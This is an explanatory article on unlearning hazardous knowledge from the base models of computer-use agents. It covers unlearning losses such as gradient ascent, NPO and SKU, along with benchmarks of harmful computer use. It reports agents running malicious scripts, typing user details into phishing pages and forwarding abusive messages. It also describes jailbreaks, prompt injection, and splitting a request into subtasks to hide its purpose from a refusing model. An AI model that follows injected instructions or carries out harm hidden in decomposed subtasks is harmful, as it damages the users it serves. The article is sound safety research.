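# Unlearning harmful knowledge in the language models behind computer-use agents

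## What unlearning tries to remove from an agent's base model

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer's software. It reads the screen, clicks, types, and sometimes runs commands. It is built around a large language model, called its base model, which usually accepts images as well as text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from an enormous body of text, some of which explains how to do damage, such as how to break into a server. A chatbot can use that knowledge to describe an attack, but an agent might also carry it out.

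Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early interest came from privacy and copyright law, since a model can memorise personal details or passages of books. Researchers later applied the same methods to hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that materially helps someone do serious harm. The model should lose this knowledge but stay good at everything else, which for an agent includes tasks such as filling in forms and editing spreadsheets. Most of the evidence so far comes from chat models or from invented, harmless facts, and it is still unclear how much of it applies to agents.

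### The agent loop

*JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to computer-use agents, divides these agents into a perception part that gathers information, a "brain" that decides what to do, and an action part that carries it out. The brain is the base model. The other two parts are mostly ordinary software, which developers often call the harness.

Suppose a user asks an agent to save the attachment from the newest email. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the base model, together with the request and a record of the steps so far. (Some agents receive the text of a web page instead of an image, or both.) The model writes some reasoning, for example, that the email program is open and the newest message is at the top, and then an action in a fixed format, such as a click at a pair of pixel coordinates. The harness performs the click and takes another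 screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of permitted steps. The full sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

After its first round of training, a language model is poor at this. It may be able to describe a screenshot, but it can't reliably give a button's exact position or choose a sensible next action after twenty earlier ones. Developers usually train it further in two stages. They first fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations, so that it assigns a high probability to the action a competent user took on each screen. Then they let it attempt tasks in a practice environment where a program checks the outcome, and they train it to repeat the choices that led to success.

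Neither stage is designed to erase anything. Whatever the model absorbed about network attacks during its first training can remain in the same weights that now also steer the mouse. The clicking and typing are harmless in themselves, and an agent needs them for every legitimate task, so a developer who wants to unlearn something has to look for a target elsewhere: in the facts and procedures that make an attack possible. (How much harmful computer use really depends on such knowledge is a separate matter, which benchmarks of harmful tasks help to settle.)

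### OSWorld, the usual test of ordinary computer use

Researchers need a measure of legitimate computer use to find out whether unlearning has damaged an agent, and the standard one is OSWorld. The original version has 369 tasks in web and desktop applications, according to LLM Stats' catalogue page *OSWorld*. The agent works in a real operating system, and a script then checks the state of the machine to see whether the agent did what the user asked. The score is the share of tasks completed correctly.

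Those tasks are short, with the median one taking a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. The best agents have little room left to improve on them. In a June 2026 comparison by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the highest score, 85.4%, on OSWorld-Verified, a cleaned-up release of the same tasks.

The research group behind the benchmark has therefore built a harder one. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent must file an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It has to follow a tutorial document, work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent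 fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average fraction passed, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks.

In the June 2026 paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. By September, the leading results were much higher. Zeeb (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks and had a partial score of 77.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

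These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because the benchmark's makers revised the task files in August and OpenAI used only the subset that runs offline. Scores for the same model also vary with the set-up. Claude Opus 5's partial score is 75.4% in the table that Zeeb reproduces, but Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, lists 70.6% from another Anthropic run and 70.2% from OpenAI's comparison. An unlearning experiment has to compare the same agent before and after unlearning, on the same task files, because a five-point loss could otherwise be an artefact of the set-up.

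Safety measures already affect these scores. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and, as Zeeb notes, scored a task as zero wherever they intervened. Unlearning could lower scores less visibly, by making the model slightly worse at everything. Small losses compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from an error, it finishes a 30-step task about 74% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes about 55% of the time. Real agents recover from some errors, so the actual effect would be smaller, but a drop that would be hard to notice in a chatbot's answers could still be serious in an agent. A steady OSWorld score would also be weak evidence that the agent had kept skills closely related to the forgotten material, such as defending a network, unless some of the tasks require them.

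### Why remove knowledge when a model can refuse

The common way to stop a model from helping with harm is to train refusals. Developers show it dangerous requests paired with replies that decline, and it learns to decline similar ones. This is relatively cheap and does little to ordinary skills. The weakness is that the model still has the knowledge, so anyone who gets past the refusal gets everything behind it. Chen and colleagues describe jailbreaks, in which an attacker rephrases a request or adds instructions until the agent complies, and prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. If the weights no longer hold the relevant knowledge, a successful jailbreak has much less to release. (Injected instructions to delete a user's files are another matter. That takes no special knowledge, and unlearning is of little use against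 it.)

A company that runs a model on its own servers has options besides unlearning. It can put filters around the model, watch for misuse, close accounts and give different customers different access. According to Zeeb, Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, offered with stricter safeguards to the general public and lighter ones to vetted security and life-science organisations. Removing the knowledge from the model would take it from the vetted organisations too. Anthropic can also use a different model to handle a request for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. If a filter blocks too many innocent requests, Anthropic can loosen it, as it did with the 5.1 release.

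Monitoring, account bans, filters and refusal training don't work for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and train further. The developer never sees the requests and cannot close an account or recall a copy. A user can leave out any filter that came with the model and fine-tune away its refusals, which are only learned behaviour. Any protection that survives has to be in the weights themselves, so the case for unlearning is strongest for these models.

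The same access also weakens the case for unlearning, because someone who can fine-tune away refusals can also fine-tune the hazardous knowledge back in, which is called relearning. Unlearning is worthwhile for an open-weight model only if relearning takes noticeably more effort, data or expertise than removing refusals. A second objection is that unlearning removes knowledge for security engineers as well as intruders, whereas a refusal can, at least in principle, depend on context.

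### What would count as removal

Every unlearning method needs a description of what the model should lose and what it should keep. The forget set contains examples that represent the first, and the retain set contains examples that represent the second. For an agent, the forget set might contain questions and answers about exploiting flaws in server software, while the retain set might contain questions about setting up the same software, or trajectories from everyday office tasks.

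When the forget set is a known part of the training data, the unlearned model should ideally behave like a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) define this strictly: over the randomness of training, the unlearned weights should have the same distribution as the retrained weights. Agreement between the two models on a list of test questions is not enough to meet this definition.

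Hazardous knowledge rarely fits this description. Nobody can list every document from which a model learned about password cracking, for example, and some of that knowledge may come from respectable textbooks. As Xu and colleagues point out, a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the knowledge. The forget set is then only a sample of what the developer wants to remove, and the developer has to hope that the model loses the rest too. The developer also usually has no retrained model for comparison, because training one would cost as much as training the original.

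Researchers have to judge unlearning by tests, and suppression can look like removal in the results. Knowledge is suppressed when the model no longer shows it but the weights still hold it, and removed when the weights no longer hold it in recoverable form. A refusal is the plainest case of suppression, and Xu and colleagues warn that refusal alone does not establish removal. A wrong answer doesn't establish it either, because a model that fails a multiple-choice test on hacking may have lost the knowledge or may have learned to answer badly whenever the subject comes up. To tell these apart, a researcher has to try to recover the knowledge by rewording the questions, training the model further, or examining its internal activity.

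### The four standard losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to minimize a number called the loss. In most unlearning methods, the loss has two main parts, a forget term to remove the unwanted material and a retain term to preserve the rest. Some methods add a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values.

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the original model. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the recorded answers likelier. **Gradient ascent** flips the sign on the forget set:

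$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. Lowering this loss makes the forget answers less likely, which is meant to roughly reverse the original training on those examples.

**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

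**KL minimization** replaces that retain term with a measure of how far the model has drifted from its former self:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Gradient difference trains the model towards the answers written in the retain set, while KL minimization trains it towards the original model's own answers, including its mistakes.

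All three share a defect in the forget term, which has no lower limit because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe a "catastrophic collapse" in which, after a short period of gradient ascent, the model's general ability drops towards zero and it produces gibberish. They explain the cause with a simple classifier. In ordinary training, the push on the correct answer's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to that answer. As the model learns, $p$ approaches 1 and the push shrinks towards zero. Gradient ascent has the same factor $1 - p$ but drives $p$ towards 0, so the push grows to its maximum and stays there. Long after the model has stopped giving the forbidden answer, each step still moves the weights as far as before, and ordinary language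 depends on those same weights. A retain term resists this drift but doesn't limit how far the forget term can fall.

Their remedy is negative preference optimization, or **NPO**. It comes from a method called direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred answer and treat every forget example as a rejected one. With $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the answer's current probability divided by its original one, the loss is

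$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^{b})\big]$$

where $b$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can never fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent push on each example multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2r^{b}}{1 + r^{b}}$$

### A worked example

Consider an example with $b = 0.1$ and a forget answer 50 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Before unlearning begins, the current and original probabilities are equal, so $r = 1$ and $W = 2/(1+1) = 1$. The first step of NPO is therefore the same as a step of gradient ascent. If $r$ later falls to $10^{-10}$, then $r^{0.1} = 0.1$ and $W = 0.2/1.1 \approx 0.18$, so the push on this example has lost more than four fifths of its strength.

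| $r$ | Average probability per token, relative to the start | Gradient-ascent weight | NPO weight $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $10^{-1}$ | 0.95 | 1 | 0.89 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.79 | 1 | 0.48 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.63 | 1 | 0.18 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.40 | 1 | 0.02 |

At $r = 10^{-10}$, the model still gives each token, on average, 63% of its former probability, as the second column shows, so it is far from having forgotten the answer completely. The ratio is tiny because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a modest drop in each of 50 tokens compounds. A small $b$ makes sense because with $b = 1$ the weight would already be down to 0.18 at $r = 0.1$, when the model had forgotten hardly anything. As $b$ approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 throughout and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

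The fading weight slows the collapse by reducing each example's influence on training as the model forgets it. Training then acts mostly on examples that the model still answers well, which reduces needless drift in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 therefore multiplies the distance by about 100 under gradient ascent and, constants aside, only doubles it under NPO. Because $W$ never reaches zero, the drift never fully stops. NPO therefore only delays the collapse, and in practice developers still add a retain term.

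### How the losses compare on invented facts

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight chat model, on all 200 and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the facts are invented, they could not have been in the model's earlier training data, and it was practical to train the ideal comparison, a model fine-tuned on only the other authors. The researchers then used a statistical test to check whether the unlearned and retrained models' outputs on questions about the authors to be forgotten could plausibly come from the same distribution. They counted a p-value above 0.05, meaning that the test found no clear difference, as meaningful forgetting.

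When 1% of the data was to be forgotten, gradient ascent came closest to the ideal at its sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. A developer could in principle stop at the best step, but that step varied from case to case with no usable pattern. At 5%, only the NPO methods passed the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while largely preserving general ability. Models trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the data to be forgotten began to give that reply to commonsense questions too.

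The retain term protected ordinary skills and, up to a point, also improved forgetting. Forgetting improved as Zhang and colleagues raised the term's weight from 0 to 2, but was worse again at a weight of 5. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The result would be roughly how a model that had never been trained on the author would respond, with a fluent answer that gets the details wrong.

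TOFU is an easy test, though. The model learned the 200 authors in one brief round of fine-tuning, and none of its other abilities depend on them. Knowledge of how to attack a server overlaps heavily with knowledge of how to run one, so the forget and retain terms would conflict much more. The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Both the losses and the test depend only on the probabilities that a model gives to its outputs. A model could score well on all of them by suppressing the knowledge without removing it, which is why later researchers examined the internals of unlearned models.

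## How much harmful computer use depends on removable knowledge

Developers need to know which knowledge an agent's harmful actions depend on before they can choose what it should unlearn. Three benchmarks of harmful computer use help to answer this, although they were designed to measure how often agents cause harm, not what knowledge the agents need. All three tested agents operating sandboxed computers, and none of these agents had undergone unlearning.

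### Three benchmarks of harmful computer use

*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) has 150 tasks, 50 in each of three categories, set in the same virtual desktop as OSWorld. In the misuse tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as harassment, disinformation or data theft. In the prompt-injection tasks, the harmful instructions come from an attacker. In the misbehaviour tasks, the agent may cause harm that nobody asked for. A language model judges each run for safety and task completion, and its judgements agree fairly well with human ones (F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect). Agents built on models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied with many of the misuse requests.

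In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) reused 150 hand-labelled runs from the benchmark. The labellers had marked 41 of the 50 misuse runs as unsafe, compared with 12 of the 50 injection runs and 8 of the 50 misbehaviour runs.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUAHarm, a benchmark of 104 tasks. Half are requests that a chatbot could also answer, such as writing fake news. The other 52 require the agent to operate a Linux machine, covering credential theft, privilege escalation, network exploitation, system disruption, data tampering, destruction of evidence and the use of attack tools. The agent gets a command line, the administrator password and at most 15 steps. A script then checks the machine, for example to see whether the firewall is off, so the score measures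 the harm done and not just the agent's willingness to do it.

Without any jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90.4% of those 52 tasks and refused 1.9%. GPT-5 had the lowest success rate, 42.3%, because it refused 55.8%. It completed all but one of the tasks it didn't refuse.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in 12 categories. The user's instruction is meant to be benign in every task. In 159 tasks, the threat is in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the job looks normal but carrying it out does damage, as when an agent forwards an outsider a document containing passwords. The agent's behavior counts as unsafe only if it leads to a concrete harmful outcome, such as typing the user's details into a phishing page rather than just opening it.

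All six open-weight agents that Ding and colleagues tested had an attack success rate above 90%, and none ever refused. The rate was 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48.0% for the larger Claude 4.5 Opus. Sonnet's rate rose to 92.7% inside CoAct-1, a multi-agent system in which one model splits the job into subtasks and another carries them out. In that test, GPT-5 assigned the subtasks and Sonnet carried them out.

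These rates are higher than the chance of harm in a single attempt, because an attack counts as successful if any of three runs ends in harm. Opus caused harm in all three runs on only 89 tasks, or about 30%. The models also date from 2025, but newer ones aren't necessarily safer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.7-Plus avoided harm on 5% of OS-BLIND's tasks.

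### Sorting the tasks by what they need

None of the benchmarks' makers sort their tasks by what an agent must know to do them, so the sorting below is the author's own, based on the published task descriptions. A task needs specialist knowledge if it requires knowledge of attacking systems that a competent user or administrator would not normally have. It needs only ordinary skill if legitimate work involves the same actions and only the purpose is bad. The third category, failure to notice harm, covers tasks in which the user wants nothing harmful but the agent misses or ignores signs that harm will follow.

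| Task, in general terms | Benchmark | What the agent needs | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a program that gives an attacker remote control of a machine | CUAHarm | Familiarity with attack tools | Specialist knowledge |
| Break the password on a protected archive | CUAHarm | Familiarity with password-cracking tools | Specialist knowledge |
| Overload a machine until it stops responding | CUAHarm | A known way to exhaust its resources | Specialist knowledge |
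| Find and display private login keys | CUAHarm | Knowing where a system stores them | Ordinary skill |
| Falsify a revenue figure in a company document | CUAHarm | Searching and editing | Ordinary skill |
| Harass someone | OS-Harm | Writing and sending messages | Ordinary skill |
| Follow an attacker's injected instructions | OS-Harm | Usually just following instructions | Failure to notice harm |
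| Enter the user's details on a fake login page | OS-BLIND | Filling in a form | Failure to notice harm |
| Run a malicious script attached to an email | OS-BLIND | Saving and running a file | Failure to notice harm |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Security staff also crack passwords, and a good administrator may well know how to overload a machine. OS-BLIND also applies its "benign" label too loosely in places. In one task, the user asks the agent to paint over the amount on a bank receipt and type in a much larger one. This is better described as ordinary skill used for harm than as a harm the agent failed to notice.

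Even so, only a small share of the tasks depend on specialist knowledge. If every misuse task in OS-Harm and all 52 of CUAHarm's computer tasks depended on it, they would make up 102 of the 502 computer-use tasks in the three benchmarks, or about a fifth, and the table shows that several of the 102 don't depend on it. The share is similarly small in a fourth benchmark, *RiOSWorld* by Yang, Shao and colleagues, where 24 of the 492 tasks involve malicious code and 30 involve harmful operating-system commands, together 11%. The rest include phishing, pop-ups, privacy leaks and misuse of everyday software. These proportions reflect which tasks researchers chose to write and don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

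### Ordinary skills have to stay

Unlearning could in principle remove the specialist knowledge that some harmful tasks require. Other harmful tasks, such as sending a harassing email, require only ordinary skills, which unlearning can't remove without also stopping the agent from sending legitimate email.

Tian and colleagues have direct evidence that harmful and harmless computer tasks draw on the same skills. They rewrote the harmful tasks to remove the malicious purpose while keeping the structure and difficulty the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had refused 30.8% of the originals, refused none of the harmless versions, and its success rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%. An agent can refuse the harmful version and still do the harmless one because the wording differs, but removing the skill would leave it unable to do either.

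Their comparison of interfaces also suggests how much harmful success owes to general ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 84.6% of the harmful tasks from the command line but 40.4% when it had to work through screenshots and mouse clicks, and it almost never refused in either setting. It presumably knew how to do most of the tasks and couldn't operate the screen well enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90.4% and 88.5%. Between the two models, then, the success rate from the command line rose by about 6 points and the rate through the graphical interface by 48. Better clicking and navigation probably explain most of that second gain, and those are the very skills that developers train agents to have. (Each model made one attempt per task, so small differences here mean little.)

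Harm can also come from combining steps that are each legitimate on their own. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built entirely from such sequences. The coding agent Claude Code, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, carried 73.63% of them through to the harmful result. Tasks like these have no single fact to put in a forget set, although some researchers have tried to make agents forget whole action sequences.

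Even the specialist knowledge overlaps with knowledge used in legitimate work, and standard unlearning methods damage both, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026). Widening the forget set to cover everything an attacker might use would soon remove far too much. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of removing all high-school chemistry from a model to prevent its misuse, and calls this "likely overbroad". The equivalent for an agent would be removing its knowledge of file permissions, network settings and shell commands.

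A narrow forget set has the opposite weakness. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts it was allowed to keep. They distinguish knowledge, which can be fairly localised, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. Unlearning is better suited to removing knowledge than to removing the capabilities that a harmful computer task tests.

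### Failing to notice harm is a matter of judgement

In most of the OS-BLIND tasks, the harm did not depend on how much the model knew. Ding and colleagues found that rewriting the benign instructions as openly malicious ones greatly reduced attack success because the better-aligned models then refused, even though their knowledge had not changed.

Ding and colleagues also reran Sonnet on 43 tasks that it had consistently refused when working alone but that the multi-agent system CoAct-1 had consistently gone ahead with. With the original instruction, Sonnet's attack success rate was 27.9%. With CoAct-1's full list of subtasks instead, the rate was 79.1%, because breaking up the request had hidden its purpose.

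The recorded runs show agents failing in several ways. In the code-injection tasks, both Claude models read a project's instructions, trusted them, and ran its set-up scripts without inspecting them. In another task, Opus recognised a sports-betting site as a gambling site and then wrote the user a guide to making money there. It also emailed an abusive message to the victim, copying it word for word. An agent that can read the abuse and still sends it does not lack knowledge. It has learned not to write such messages, but apparently not that delivering them is also harmful. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under benign instructions, also attributes the problem to how an agent carries out its task.

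Training on behaviour can make an agent avoid harm much more often. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 2,740 trajectories, of which 81 showed an agent refusing. The trained model avoided harm on 66.3% of OS-BLIND's tasks, compared with only 13.0% when those 81 examples were left out. Including the refusals lowered success on OSWorld from 53.2% to 49.7%, but both figures beat the original model's 41.8%. The avoidance rate is a rough measure, because it also counts runs in which the agent failed to finish. Still, it is hard to see what knowledge an unlearning method could have erased to get the same result.

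Unlearning might even make agents worse at avoiding harm. When Opus received malware as an email attachment, it opened the script first and spotted names in the code that revealed its purpose. Sonnet looked too late or not closely enough. Spotting malware requires some knowledge of what it looks like, which is the sort of knowledge a cybersecurity forget set would contain. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that removing knowledge of vulnerabilities could leave a model unable to recognise and avoid them. The OS-BLIND runs don't test this risk, because nobody compared the same agent before and after unlearning, but any evaluation of an unlearned agent should include tasks of this kind.

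### Do the gravest harms need specialist knowledge?

A defender of unlearning can accept all of this and reply that harmful tasks should be weighed by severity rather than counted. Breaking into a hospital's network is far worse than sending a cruel email. If the most serious harms mostly depend on specialist knowledge, removing that knowledge would be worthwhile even if most harmful tasks stayed possible.

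None of the three benchmarks ranks its tasks by severity, so testing this reply means reading the tasks and judging how bad their outcomes would be. Some tasks support the reply. For example, one of the most serious outcomes in CUAHarm is giving an attacker remote control of a machine, and the agent has to produce the means to do it.

OS-BLIND's malware category, by contrast, is strong evidence that agents can do serious harm without knowledge that unlearning could remove. Ding and colleagues' example tasks include scripts that hand control of the computer to an outsider, encrypt the user's files as ransomware does, flood a server with traffic, or delete the user's documents. These outcomes are as serious as any in CUAHarm, but in every case someone else has already written the script and the agent only has to run it. EvoCUA-8B, a small open-weight agent, did so in 84.4% of the category's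 32 tasks. In the sabotage tasks, the agent typically copies a destructive command from an email, and one of the fraud tasks is to send the finance team a forged payment request in the chief executive's name.

Some of CUAHarm's more alarming tasks are easier than they sound. To plant a trojan, the agent replaces a system command with a doctored version already on the machine. To create a hidden administrator account, it uses the password it was given at the start. An attacker who had neither the doctored program nor the password would need to know much more.

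The severity of a harm is a poor guide to how much the agent has to know, because a file can already contain the knowledge. Unlearning might stop an agent from writing a malicious script, but it would not stop the agent from running one.

The reply is more convincing for attacks that these benchmarks leave out. Most runs of CUAHarm's tasks finish in 8 to 10 steps, and the published examples don't require an agent to discover an unknown flaw, get into a defended network without a password, or keep an intrusion going for days. Attacks like that could do the most damage, and an agent without specialist knowledge would probably struggle with them, so they are the best case for unlearning in agents. To test whether unlearning works against such attacks, researchers would need tasks in which the agent has to find the way in and write the attack code itself.

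## Learning harmful answers and subtracting them: the SKU method

Early work on removing harmful knowledge dealt with a much simpler case than an attack on a defended network. The aim was to stop a model from giving useful answers to harmful questions. Gradient ascent could do this, but it tended to badly damage the model. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) tried a less direct method called Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning, or SKU. They trained a copy of the model to be more harmful, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model.

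All the evidence for SKU comes from language models answering single questions, and those models are now old. But SKU was an early attempt to remove harmful knowledge while keeping performance on normal prompts, and researchers still use its central operation.

### Training a harmful copy

The forget set contains harmful questions with harmful answers from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The pairs need not have been in the model's original training data. A second set contains ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common falsehoods. The loss for training the copy has three parts, which Liu and colleagues call modules.

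The *guided distortion module* is ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful pairs. In the notation used for the standard losses, and leaving aside constant factors, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The *random disassociation module* pairs each harmful question with $k$ harmful answers that belong to other questions. A question about ruining a neighbour's lawn might come with instructions for robbing a bank. If $R(x)$ is the set of mismatched answers for question $x$, the loss is

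$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{y' \in R(x)} -\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\Big]$$

Harmful answers vary greatly, so this module is meant to teach the copy a wider range of them. The later subtraction should then cover more than the exact pairs in the forget set. Liu and colleagues also wanted to keep the unlearned model from replacing one harmful answer with another.

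The *preservation divergence module* uses the ordinary questions. According to the paper's description, it pushes the copy away from the original model on these questions, and the subtraction then reverses the effect:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses. For Llama-2-7B, the weights were 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and training ran for at most 1,000 steps of two examples each, which is very little for language-model training.

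### Subtracting the weight change

The second stage borrows an idea that Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Fine-tuning moves each of a model's weights by some amount, and the list of all these movements is called a task vector. Adding the vector to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it should make the model worse at whatever the fine-tuning taught. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ for those of the harmful copy,

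$$\tau = \theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - s\,\tau$$

Here $s$ is a scaling factor. SKU has no such setting and subtracts the whole change, so $s = 1$.

A toy model with three weights shows what the scaling factor does. The original weights are $(1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.8)$, and harmful training moves them to $(1.4,\ 0.7,\ 0.8)$, so $\tau = (0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$. In this example, the model's tendency to give harmful answers is the sum of the first two weights, and the damage to its ordinary skill is the square of the second weight's distance from 0.5.

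| $s$ | New weights | Harmful tendency | Damage to ordinary skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.16 |

Doubling $s$ from 1 to 2 doubles the reduction in harmful tendency, from 0.6 to 1.2, but quadruples the damage. The damage is small at first because the original weights were already well suited to ordinary tasks, so small changes in any direction do little damage. A real model has billions of weights and won't follow such simple curves, but a large enough $s$ will break it. All the damage comes from the second weight, which affects both harmful tendency and ordinary tasks. If harmful training had moved only the first weight, subtraction would have done no damage at any scale.

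The stated purpose of the preservation module is therefore puzzling. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the original weights, as in the damage column. If harmful training moves the copy away from the original on ordinary questions, subtraction moves the new model about as far in the opposite direction. In the example, the second weight is 0.7 in the harmful copy and 0.3 after subtraction, and the damage is 0.04 in both cases. Keeping the copy close to the original on ordinary questions would make more sense, because the weight change would then hardly affect them.

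Oddly, the paper's equations do this as printed. The paper defines the divergence with a minus sign, and its update rule increases this quantity where it would normally decrease it, so the two reversals cancel out. The paper doesn't make clear which version produced the results.

### How much harm SKU removed, and at what cost

Liu and colleagues tested SKU on OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, open-weight models that they describe as pretrained. These were probably not the chat versions, since before unlearning they gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful questions. The researchers used 100 harmful questions from the forget set, 100 harmful questions that the model had not seen during unlearning, and 100 ordinary questions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer to a harmful question was harmful.

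They measured the quality of ordinary answers in two ways. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, here GPT-2, and a lower score means more fluent text. BLEURT measures how close an answer is in meaning to the original model's answer, and a higher score means a closer match. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Method | Harmful answers, forget set | Harmful answers, unseen questions | Perplexity, ordinary questions | BLEURT, ordinary questions |
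|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.84 | 0.850 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 52% | 51% | 15.78 | −0.852 |
| Plain task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.22 | −1.341 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 | −2.115 |
| Gradient ascent with random ordinary answers | 3.5% | 5% | over 1,000 | −1.995 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.86 | −1.211 |

Results were similar for the other two models. SKU lowered the harmful rate on the forget set from 54% to 3% for OPT-2.7B and from 55.5% to 3% for Llama-2-13B, and both models had a harmful rate of 4% on unseen questions. Gradient ascent lowered the rates slightly further, but its perplexity was above 1,000, which means the models produced nonsense, while models treated with SKU could still write sentences.

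SKU's effect on ordinary answers is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues describe the unlearned Llama-2-7B's perplexity as better than the pretrained model's, but it is worse, at 24.86 compared with 19.84. The BLEURT score fell from 0.85 to −1.21. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, because the original model's score seems to come from comparing its answers with themselves, and even fine-tuning on safe answers lowered the score to −0.85. Neither perplexity nor BLEURT measures whether the answers were correct. Liu and colleagues didn't report accuracy on TruthfulQA, although the benchmark was designed to measure it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, later called the usual evaluation of unlearned models' outputs inadequate and added measures such as the diversity of the words a model uses.

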